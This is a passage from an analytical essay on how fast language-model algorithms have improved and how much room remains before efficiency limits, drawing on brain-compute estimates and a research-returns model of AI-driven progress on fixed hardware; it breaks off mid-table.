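Ho's best guess is that language-model methods become about 10 times as efficient each year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He also gives a reason one might doubt this estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. But the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

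### What the known inventions add up to

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing inventions one at a time. They took a small Transformer, replaced one component, such as the optimizer or the method for tracking word order, with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the newer versions and the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer made the model 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements must have overlapped.

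For inventions they could not test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other papers. They counted a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total for all inventions, tested and untested, was only 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

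To check whether the gains grow with scale, they then trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest fell in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTMs and $C^{-0.093}$ for modern Transformers, where $C$ is training compute. For Transformers without the main improvements made since 2017, the exponent was almost the same, at 0.089. The later improvements therefore helped by about the same factor at every size, while the advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower level. It would be about 77-fold at the amounts of training compute used in 2017.

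The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. With a hundred times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 29 times larger and the training text 3.5 times longer, whereas Chinchilla scaling makes each about ten times larger. Following Kaplan's rule wasted little compute at the sizes his group had tested, but more as budgets grew.

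Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to a typical training budget for 2023, about $10^{22}$ FLOP.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 times |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The remaining factor of 6.5, between 3,360 and 22,000, could come from better data, inventions the group did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

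Those errors could be large. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, and the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets to which the researchers extrapolated. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% moves the total gain to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Engineers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers but not large LSTMs, which might scale better with the same effort than they did here. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain was much more robust to these checks than the total was.

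### Measured progress without new ideas

A gain that grows with scale can look like a steady supply of inventions. Suppose a laboratory adopts the scale-dependent method from the earlier invented example, whose gain over the old one is proportional to $C^{0.2}$. If a later run uses a thousand times as much compute, the gain rises by a factor of

$$1000^{0.2} \approx 4.$$

A method that saved a factor of 10 in compute in the first run saves a factor of 40 in a run a thousand times larger, even though nobody has invented anything new. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes about five years. Throughout that time, someone using the old method as a baseline would measure algorithmic progress of about 33% a year.

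The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply faster growth than this. The gain of a Transformer over an LSTM would grow as $C^{0.28}$ if $C$ is the LSTM's compute, or as $C^{0.39}$ if it is the Transformer's. A thousandfold increase in compute would then multiply the gain by about 7 in the first case and 15 in the second.

The same series of runs shows how much the choice of reference algorithm matters:

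| Compute used | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method as first adopted |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 10 | 1 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 40 | 1 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 160 | 1 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, as compute budgets grow, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary Transformers. For a laboratory that already uses Transformers, the second comparison better reflects what its researchers are adding.

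If budgets in the illustrative case stopped growing at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the laboratory would keep its 160-fold gain over the old method, but this source of measured progress would end. People who train only small models have gained little from it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

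### Ideas that work only in large models

Some improvements are useless or even harmful until a model is large. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues call these compute-dependent in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and tried to identify them by training small language models of two sizes. Josephson, one of the researchers, describes a scaled-down GPT-2 in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). It had about 165 million parameters instead of the original 1.5 billion.

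They expected three of the improvements they tested to help at any scale: layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network stable; RoPE, a way of encoding word order; and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing how words relate to each other. Together these gave a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. Some of that gain is in speed alone, because FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the number of operations.

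The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. The harm shrank with scale, but neither size was large enough to show a benefit. One such change is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major problem, and it became important only as models grew. For the large gains, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results. The first Transformers, for example, matched earlier translation systems with between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the compute. The one-fiftieth figure favors the Transformer because it comes from a comparison with an ensemble, which combines several models and therefore uses more compute.

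If the best ideas look useless in small tests, researchers without much compute may discard them. Josephson concludes that this would make it harder for AI systems to improve themselves rapidly on fixed hardware. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though fewer runs worldwide are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of H100 chips, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago.

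Gundlach's experiments partly support Davidson. The Transformer's steeper improvement with scale was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so researchers can sometimes detect a scale-dependent advantage with little compute by comparing small models of several sizes. That would not work for an idea that helps only when a large model runs short of memory or becomes unstable.

### How much came from better data?

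In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Early language models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data, which suggests that it makes a difference. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, including the success of reinforcement learning. But he attributes that success partly to data too, because earlier training had made models good enough to earn some reward from the start.

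Patel and Han tested the idea directly by combining seven training recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025, with seven collections of text from the same years. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

Together, these gains are smaller than their product. Multiplying them would give about 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined yearly rate of 1.57, which compounds to about 15 over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Even so, a developer who already has the best data seems to gain less from the best recipe.

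The importance of data also depends on the test. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, gave worse results than training on the much smaller collection from 2019, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Ho's 2024 study measured loss on fixed texts, which responds less to better training data than exam scores do. Data could therefore explain much of the rapid progress on exams but little of the 22,000-fold gain.

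Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering. They have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and a developer who filters too strictly will run short of text and have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also think their experiment understates the value of better recipes, many of which kept large runs from failing or running out of memory. Such recipes may make large models possible even if they save no compute in small ones.

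### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes roughly estimates how much different changes have contributed, relying heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. He thinks better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, have made training at most ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes, and 2 for tricks that Gundlach's group did not study.

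He treats three other kinds of improvement separately. Developers have found ways for models to handle much longer texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. They have also used better data, whose effect he doesn't quantify either. And they keep adapting their programs to new chips, which might make the programs 20 times more efficient than a careless first version before they reach the limit on how fully a chip can be used. He also lists changes that he thinks fit poorly into any measure of efficiency, such as long reasoning and training on human feedback.

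This makes Byrnes doubt the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, which would be about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of chip capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might count that as a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider would see only a company using more chips as well as before. However, Amodei was describing the rate at that time, and several commenters thought it could have been lower in earlier years.

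One commenter objected that Gundlach's group had tested six inventions, while the field has produced more than forty. A member of the group replied that many of the others came after 2023, outside the period the study set out to explain. That reply doesn't justify Byrnes's use of the study for later years, because his only allowance for everything left out is a factor of 2. Another objection was that experiments with tiny models could miss gains that appear in larger ones, which would make Byrnes's tenfold figure too low.

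A third kind of improvement came from training models to reason and training them on human feedback. A small model with this training can match a much larger one without it, so in principle the gain can be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the move to early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly ten times more compute on some difficult tests. These gains should count as algorithmic progress, and Byrnes's tenfold figure is better read as an estimate for one component of that progress.

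The evidence on hardware tuning supports him. The same critic pointed out that large training runs used about 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and about 40% in 2024, so years of work had mostly offset the growing difficulty of coordinating more chips. But if the number of chips stopped growing, so would that difficulty, and the same engineers could produce real efficiency gains until chip use reached its ceiling.

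### If training budgets stopped growing

In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects growth in compute to slow by around 2029 because of limits on investment or chip factories, and says AI progress might not slow until two or three years later. If the first general-purpose system arrived while compute was growing slowly, or if its software improved much faster than anyone could build chips, most of the rates measured so far would be a poor guide, because they come from years when training budgets grew rapidly.

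The experiment by Patel and Han comes closest to measuring progress with compute held fixed. It found that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about five years, compared with about two at the rate in Ho's 2024 study. Their figure could be too low for large models because it leaves out post-training and any gains that appear only at scale. It could also be too high for a future with fixed compute, because part of the gain came from filtering the same stock of web pages more carefully, which developers can't keep doing indefinitely.

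Ho observes that models improved a great deal in the year before his essay, even though training compute hardly grew. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Developers can get better data by building new tasks for reinforcement learning, not only by collecting more web pages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow the acceleration of progress but not stop it.

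A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could also do larger runs by training for longer. Training for a year instead of three months would use four times the compute, which would raise a gain proportional to $C^{0.2}$ by about a third. The laboratory could lengthen its runs this way once or twice before they became too long to be useful.

A new scale-dependent idea would matter much more. If a method broke even with the Transformer at $10^{18}$ FLOP and its advantage then grew with training compute $C$ as $C^{0.2}$, a laboratory that already trained its models with $10^{27}$ FLOP would become about 63 times more efficient as soon as it switched, without any more chips. Gundlach and colleagues identified only two scale-dependent changes in the eleven years to 2023, one of which corrected an earlier mistake, and that is too few to predict when the next might come.

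## How much room would the first system leave for improvement?

Past gains show how fast methods have improved, but nobody can directly measure how far they still are from the efficiency limit. The human brain is one working example of a general learner, and researchers can estimate how much computation a machine would need to do what it does. If the first general-purpose AI system needed more computation than a brain to reach the same ability, software could in principle improve by at least the difference.

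### From a lifetime of learning to the limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives the most explicit estimate of this kind. It puts the room for better software at about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more.

They assume that a human lifetime of learning is equivalent to about $10^{24}$ FLOP and that the first system trains on $10^{29}$ FLOP. The second number is the training compute of a hypothetical "GPT-6" that exceeds GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. (The note predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the number is not an estimate for that model.) If an operation in the AI is as useful as one in the brain, the AI is five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a human.

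The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that better data and better learning algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The full sum is

$$\log_{10}\frac{10^{29}}{10^{24}} + (4 \text{ to } 10) = 9 \text{ to } 15,$$

and 12 is the midpoint.

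These orders of magnitude describe how much more a system could achieve with the same training compute, not how much less compute could train the original system. Fifteen orders of magnitude below $10^{29}$ FLOP is $10^{14}$ FLOP, which is about a tenth of a second of brain activity on the same assumptions and far too little to learn a profession. Davidson and Houlden also draw this distinction and expect much less room for shrinking the training run.

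### Where the brain figure comes from

The $10^{24}$ is $10^{15}$ operations per second multiplied by $10^9$ seconds (about thirty years). The number of seconds is fairly certain, but the number of operations per second is much less so. The most thorough investigation of the latter is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He summarises the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020).

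Carlsmith relies mainly on counting signals. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, this comes to $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. He thinks this range plausibly also covers the changes by which the brain learns, though he is less sure of that.

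As a check, Carlsmith compares part of the brain with an image-recognition network that uses about $10^9$ operations per image. People recognise around ten images a second, so the network would need $10^{10}$ operations per second to match that rate. If the task takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and the network would have to be 100 times larger to match people fully, the estimate for the whole brain is $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second. He calls the capacity share and the factor of 100 "very made-up". A similar calculation from models of the retina gives up to $10^{20}$, but he gives it less weight.

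He concludes that it is more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ at less than 10%. The table shows how the choice changes Forethought's sum.

| Brain's FLOP per second | Lifetime of learning (FLOP) | Gap from a $10^{29}$ system | Total room |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 7 | 11 to 17 |
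| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 5 | 9 to 15 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 3 | 7 to 13 |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ | −1 | 3 to 9 |

A lower figure for the brain means that it learns more efficiently, so the AI is further behind. In the bottom row, the AI is already more efficient than the brain, so the only room for improvement is beyond the brain's level.

Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough, not what the minimum would be. He compares the brain to an old bridge. Someone who counts 100,000 bricks in it knows that 100,000 bricks are enough to span the river, but another design might need far fewer. He also finds the arguments for going below his range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ more convincing than those for going above it. Both points suggest more room for improvement.

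### Starting from a smaller training run

The first system's training compute is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that the supply of chips would allow a training run of between $10^{29}$ and $5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP by 2030. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the largest training systems of 2028, if companies build them, could train models with about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden used $10^{28}$ FLOP as their central assumption.

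A much smaller training run might also be enough. Suppose a system trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP qualified, which is about 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's figures. It would have used 500 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, or about 2.7 orders of magnitude more. Adding the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude gives a total of 6.7 to 12.7.

| First system's training compute (FLOP) | Gap to the brain | Total room |
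|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.7 | 6.7 to 12.7 |
| $10^{28}$ | 4 | 8 to 14 |
| $5 \times 10^{28}$ | 4.7 | 8.7 to 14.7 |
| $10^{29}$ | 5 | 9 to 15 |
| $5 \times 10^{30}$ | 6.7 | 10.7 to 16.7 |

Davidson and Houlden give a wider range, 6 to 16, because they let the gap to the brain vary from 2 to 6 instead of fixing it at 4. The differences between the rows are smaller than the uncertainty within each row. Even so, a system built on a modest budget leaves less room for improvement than a brute-force system would, because some of the improvements have already been made, as in the example of systems A and B at the start.

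These calculations assume that the AI and the person end up equally able, but the AI would probably have a wider range. The first general-purpose system is about as good as skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, which no single person is. If matching its range took a hundred specialists who each learned for thirty years, their learning would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the gap from $5 \times 10^{26}$ would shrink from 2.7 orders of magnitude to 0.7. That overstates the correction, because each specialist would learn to see, speak and reason from scratch, while a single learner would have to do so only once. The right number is probably between 0.7 and 2.7 orders of magnitude.

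Weaknesses would instead widen the gap. If the system still had worse judgement than a skilled researcher, and fixing that by brute force took ten times as much training, the gap would grow by one order of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden assume that the trained system does as much useful work per operation as an expert's brain. If it instead needed $10^{17}$ operations per second to do one person's job, its developers could hope to reduce the computation needed to run it by a factor of 100. A comparison of training compute would not include this potential improvement.

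### Is the comparison with the brain fair?

A newborn's brain starts with wiring and drives that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the $10^{24}$ figure leaves out that process. One could argue that a fair comparison should include it, in which case the AI might be the more efficient learner.

The size of the genome is a good reason not to count evolution in the brain's training compute. Davidson and Houlden say the human genome can hold at most about $10^9$ bits. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, estimates that an adult's synapses store up to $10^{15}$ bits. If they store that much, the genome could specify at most about a millionth of it. Evolution therefore looks more like designing a training method than like training itself, and a model's training compute doesn't include the failed experiments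 of the researchers who designed its training method.

A millionth can still matter a lot, since a good learning rule might take few bits to write down and greatly reduce the learning needed. But if such a rule exists, it is evidence of what an algorithm can do, however long evolution took to find it. How much searching evolution had to do is more relevant to how quickly people could find something as good.

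Another worry is that neurons do not add and multiply numbers as chips do. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), Carlsmith says his estimates do not require them to. He asks what a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks. He avoids asking how many FLOP the brain is "equivalent" to, which he compares to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to.

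Memory is a harder problem. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Cannell estimates that one 2021 graphics chip could perform a brain's operations at the brain's pace but has less than a thousandth of the brain's memory. A developer would need about 1,000 chips to hold one brain-sized network. Those chips could run 1,000 copies at once, though each copy would use far more energy than a brain because the chips have to move so much data.

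An algorithm as efficient as the brain's might run badly on chips designed for today's models, so better algorithms on the same hardware may not close the whole efficiency gap with the brain. Chips can also do useful things that neurons can't, such as use the same weights in many parts of a network, so the best algorithm for a chip need not resemble the brain's.

### How much better than a brain?

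The estimate for improvement beyond the brain is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Its midpoint, 7, is larger than the gap to the brain in every row of the last table, but this is also the least certain part of the total. Davidson and Houlden list seven possible gains.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
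| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Faster and richer communication between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All together | | 4 to 14 |

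Some entries are based on short calculations. The one for human variation starts from a guess that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would take roughly ten times the computation. The factor for relevant material begins at 3 because an AI can study for 24 hours a day and a person for at most about eight. Other entries are guesses about large and vague possibilities. For example, the brain's signals travel slowly and each synapse can adjust only in response to what happens nearby, but it is hard to say how much a learner would gain without those limits.

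The largest gain comes from applying Chinchilla scaling, which uses about 20 tokens of data per parameter, to the brain. If a synapse counts as a parameter and a second of experience as one data point, the brain has $10^{14}$ parameters and only $10^9$ data points. With the same $10^{24}$ FLOP as the brain, a Chinchilla-scaled network would be about a thousandth of the size and have nearly 2,000 times as much experience, which is more than any animal lives long enough to get. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for the paper that a network with the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters would match the brain using 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

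Taken literally, this means the brain's learning algorithm could produce a human-level mind with about $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. That is only three times what Patel and Han used for each of their small language models, and one V100 chip could perform that much computation in under four days. Even Steven Byrnes's guess that a single gaming GPU would be enough for training doesn't obviously require a figure this low.

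The choice of units probably explains much of this. A second of sight and sound contains far more information than a fragment of a word. Cannell puts one glance at about 100,000 bits after compression, compared with about 10 bits for a word, and estimates that a lifetime's experience contains about as much information as the brain can store. Measured in bits, the brain is much less short of data. Much of what we see is repetitive, though, so the number of bits overstates how much we can learn from a glance. If the true gain from more data were at most a factor of 100, the top of the combined range would fall from 14 to 11.

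### Is the brain already near the limit?

Cannell thinks the brain leaves much less room for improvement. He argues that, given its size, it uses at most about ten times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computations. It runs on roughly 10 watts. It is also about a million times slower than a computer chip, but he considers this a sensible tradeoff, because running slowly lets the brain keep an enormous memory in constant use without overheating. People also recognise objects within a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps between groups of neurons. This suggests that learning has found circuits close to the shortest possible for the task.

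These arguments mostly concern hardware. Chips near their energy limit can still run inefficient programs, so the brain's energy efficiency does not limit how much algorithms could improve on a given set of chips. Cannell's evidence on learning is more relevant. AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, which he estimates is as many as a professional plays in ten years of training, but it examined at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a professional does. In language, he estimates that models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to perform roughly as well. He concedes that this comparison is hard to interpret, because a child learns words while seeing and touching what they refer to.

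Cannell concludes that the brain learns about as well as any conventional machine could with the same power, size and ten billion moments of experience. Most of Forethought's gains come from removing those constraints. An AI can have more experience and better lessons than any person, and it can be larger than a brain. The brain could therefore be close to the best possible learner under its own conditions and still be orders of magnitude short of what $10^{24}$ FLOP could achieve under better ones.

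Cannell also leaves out the efficiency of the methods people learn, such as those for discovering theories or designing algorithms, which may have a lot of room for improvement. A modern physics student has the same kind of brain as Newton's contemporaries but can solve problems that defeated all of them. If Cannell is right about learning and such methods add little, the system trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would have 2.7 orders of magnitude of improvement left rather than 6.7 to 12.7.

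Other readers think Forethought's range is too narrow. Davidson and Houlden lowered its top from 14 to 10, partly because 14 seemed extremely high and partly because some of the seven gains may overlap. Lukas Finnveden, who also studies AI takeoff, did not find 14 so extreme for a limit on arbitrarily advanced technology. He pointed out that transistor costs fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted picking a favourable example. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had made, whereas this range starts from the brain.

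Finnveden's objection about the historical record was more persuasive. Davidson and Houlden had cited the fact that measured gains in language-model training rarely exceed two orders of magnitude as a reason for some scepticism about the high end of the range. But those gains are reductions in the compute needed to match an old model, while the range is about how much more a system could do with the same compute. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument.

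Another critic asked why fundamentally better learning algorithms should be worth 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson answered that he had asked experts to guess and had others review the results. He accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than his model allowed. The range is best read as a summary of informed guesses, which is better than nothing, but no observation so far helps distinguish a true figure of 3 from one of 16.

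### Why nobody can prove where the limit is

For a few problems, such as sorting by comparing pairs of items, mathematicians can prove the minimum amount of computation required. Each comparison has two possible results, so $k$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^k$ of the $n!$ orders in which a list of $n$ items might start. The proof works because the task is exactly defined and the rules allow only one way of learning about the list.

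Such proofs are rare when a program's steps are unrestricted. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, a precisely defined and very well-studied problem. The schoolbook method for two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and later researchers have brought the exponent down to about 2.37, though with methods too cumbersome for practical use. The only proven limit is that the exponent can't be below 2, since the answer alone contains $n^2$ numbers. Nobody knows where between 2 and about 2.37 the lowest possible exponent lies.

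General intelligence, in the sense of doing "nearly all intellectual work", is too vague a problem to base a proof on, and such work usually needs only a good enough answer. A scientist also has to understand only the world we live in, whereas a sorting method has to handle every possible list. That world has regularities that make learning much easier than in the worst case, but nobody can list them in advance.

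The mathematical minimum for training compute is close to zero, because someone who already knew a trained model's weights could enter them without doing any training. Davidson and Houlden mention a milder version of this shortcut, in which an AI writes knowledge directly into a program instead of making the program learn it. A useful efficiency limit has to mean the best that anyone could do without already having the answer, which depends on what people and AI systems can discover.

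Physics does not settle the matter either. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and Carlsmith calculates from it that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ standard operations per second. This upper limit does not show how many operations a mind needs.

### What an order of magnitude buys

Effective compute is hard to interpret when the gains are this large, because nobody could run the original method at that scale to see what it produced. The upper estimate for the system trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would raise its effective compute to about $2.5 \times 10^{39}$ FLOP. If the original method followed Chinchilla scaling, a real run of that size would need more than 100,000 times as much text as the indexed web, which Epoch AI estimates at about 500 trillion words.

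Better algorithms can provide more copies of a system, faster copies or more capable ones. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that, once AIs match the best people, each tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, with ability higher by about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill within a profession. The table extends his rates to the example above.

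| Orders of magnitude | Copies | Speed | Gain in ability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.25 times | 1.2 |
| 2.7 (level with the brain) | 19 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 6.7 (low estimate of the limit) | 1,600 times | 4.5 times | 8 |
| 12.7 (high estimate of the limit) | 1.1 million times | 17 times | 15 |

Greenblatt's example uses six orders of magnitude of improvement. In his example, a company starts with 20,000 copies of an AI, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working 50 times as fast as a person. (The factor of 50 includes never stopping for sleep and coordinating better than people do.) Together they supply as much labour as a million such researchers. After the improvement, the company has around 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers, and each is about six standard deviations better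 than the best person.

In a profession of two million people, the best member is about five standard deviations above the median. A gain of six more standard deviations would be larger than the gap between the median member and the best. Greenblatt thinks the human range ends seven to nine standard deviations above the median, so the bottom rows of the table describe abilities with no human example.

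His figure for ability comes mainly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on tests such as the LSAT and the GRE, and he estimates that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparing brain size with IQ suggests two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the training of AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four. He stays near the low end because he expects AI progress to resemble past AI progress at first. He also considers a version based on rank, in which each order of magnitude improves a system's rank twentyfold, for example from 2,000th best in a field to 100th. He thinks rank may better describe progress among top human experts, but that it understates progress beyond them. For example, he expects that the best Go program would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths.

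One order of magnitude can provide both extra copies and extra ability with some kinds of improvement, but only extra ability with others. Suppose engineers cut the compute needed for each pass through a network to a tenth. With the same training compute and Chinchilla scaling, they can train a network 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much data. It will be more capable, and since each parameter now takes a tenth as much compute to run, the whole network will take about a third as much as the old one. The increase in copies that the same chips can run is therefore close to Greenblatt's threefold increase. If the improvement instead lets a network learn from a tenth of the data, each pass takes as much compute as before. The developers can train a more capable system, but the same chips will run no more copies of it. Several of the gains that Davidson and Houlden expect beyond the brain, such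 as better teaching material, are of this second kind, so the copy counts in the bottom rows of the table may be too high.

Extra ability may also help less in some kinds of work than in others. Greenblatt points out that the best researchers at an AI company seem to achieve far more than typical ones with the same chips, so returns to ability in AI research probably don't disappear just above the human range. They could still fall steeply a few standard deviations beyond it. Even a researcher who always chose the right experiment would still have to run it, and would avoid only the experiments that would have failed.

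## How fast would the remaining progress come?

A gap of six orders of magnitude between the first general-purpose system and the efficiency limit could close within a year or stay mostly open for decades. If AI systems do the research, every improvement lets the same chips do more of it. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

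### A model of improvement on fixed hardware

Economists already have a model for this. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain how productivity grows across a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. In words, software improves faster when more research goes into it, and more slowly when it is already good. In symbols,

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta},$$

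where $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $R$ is the research effort going into it and $\theta$ sets the overall pace.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.4, then once software is twice as efficient, the same research effort improves it 24% more slowly.

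When research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, efficiency eventually does too. Efficiency can grow steadily only if $R^\lambda$ and $A^\beta$ grow equally fast, so it grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as effort. This ratio, called the returns to research, or $r$, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many copies, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. (This ignores the computation that experiments need, which would not grow.) The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and each doubling of efficiency takes

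$$2^{\beta-\lambda} = 2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$$

times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if $r$ is above 1 and longer if it is below.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in their 2025 paper for Forethought with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18, the resulting four AIs need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in six weeks, and progress accelerates. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only when the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

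If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 1.25, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about 7.5 times as long as the first. If $r$ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.09 times as long as the one before, and ten take about 15.2 times as long as the first. The table gives times for larger gains, again in multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

| Gain in efficiency | $r$ = 0.8 | $r$ = 1 | $r$ = 1.25 |
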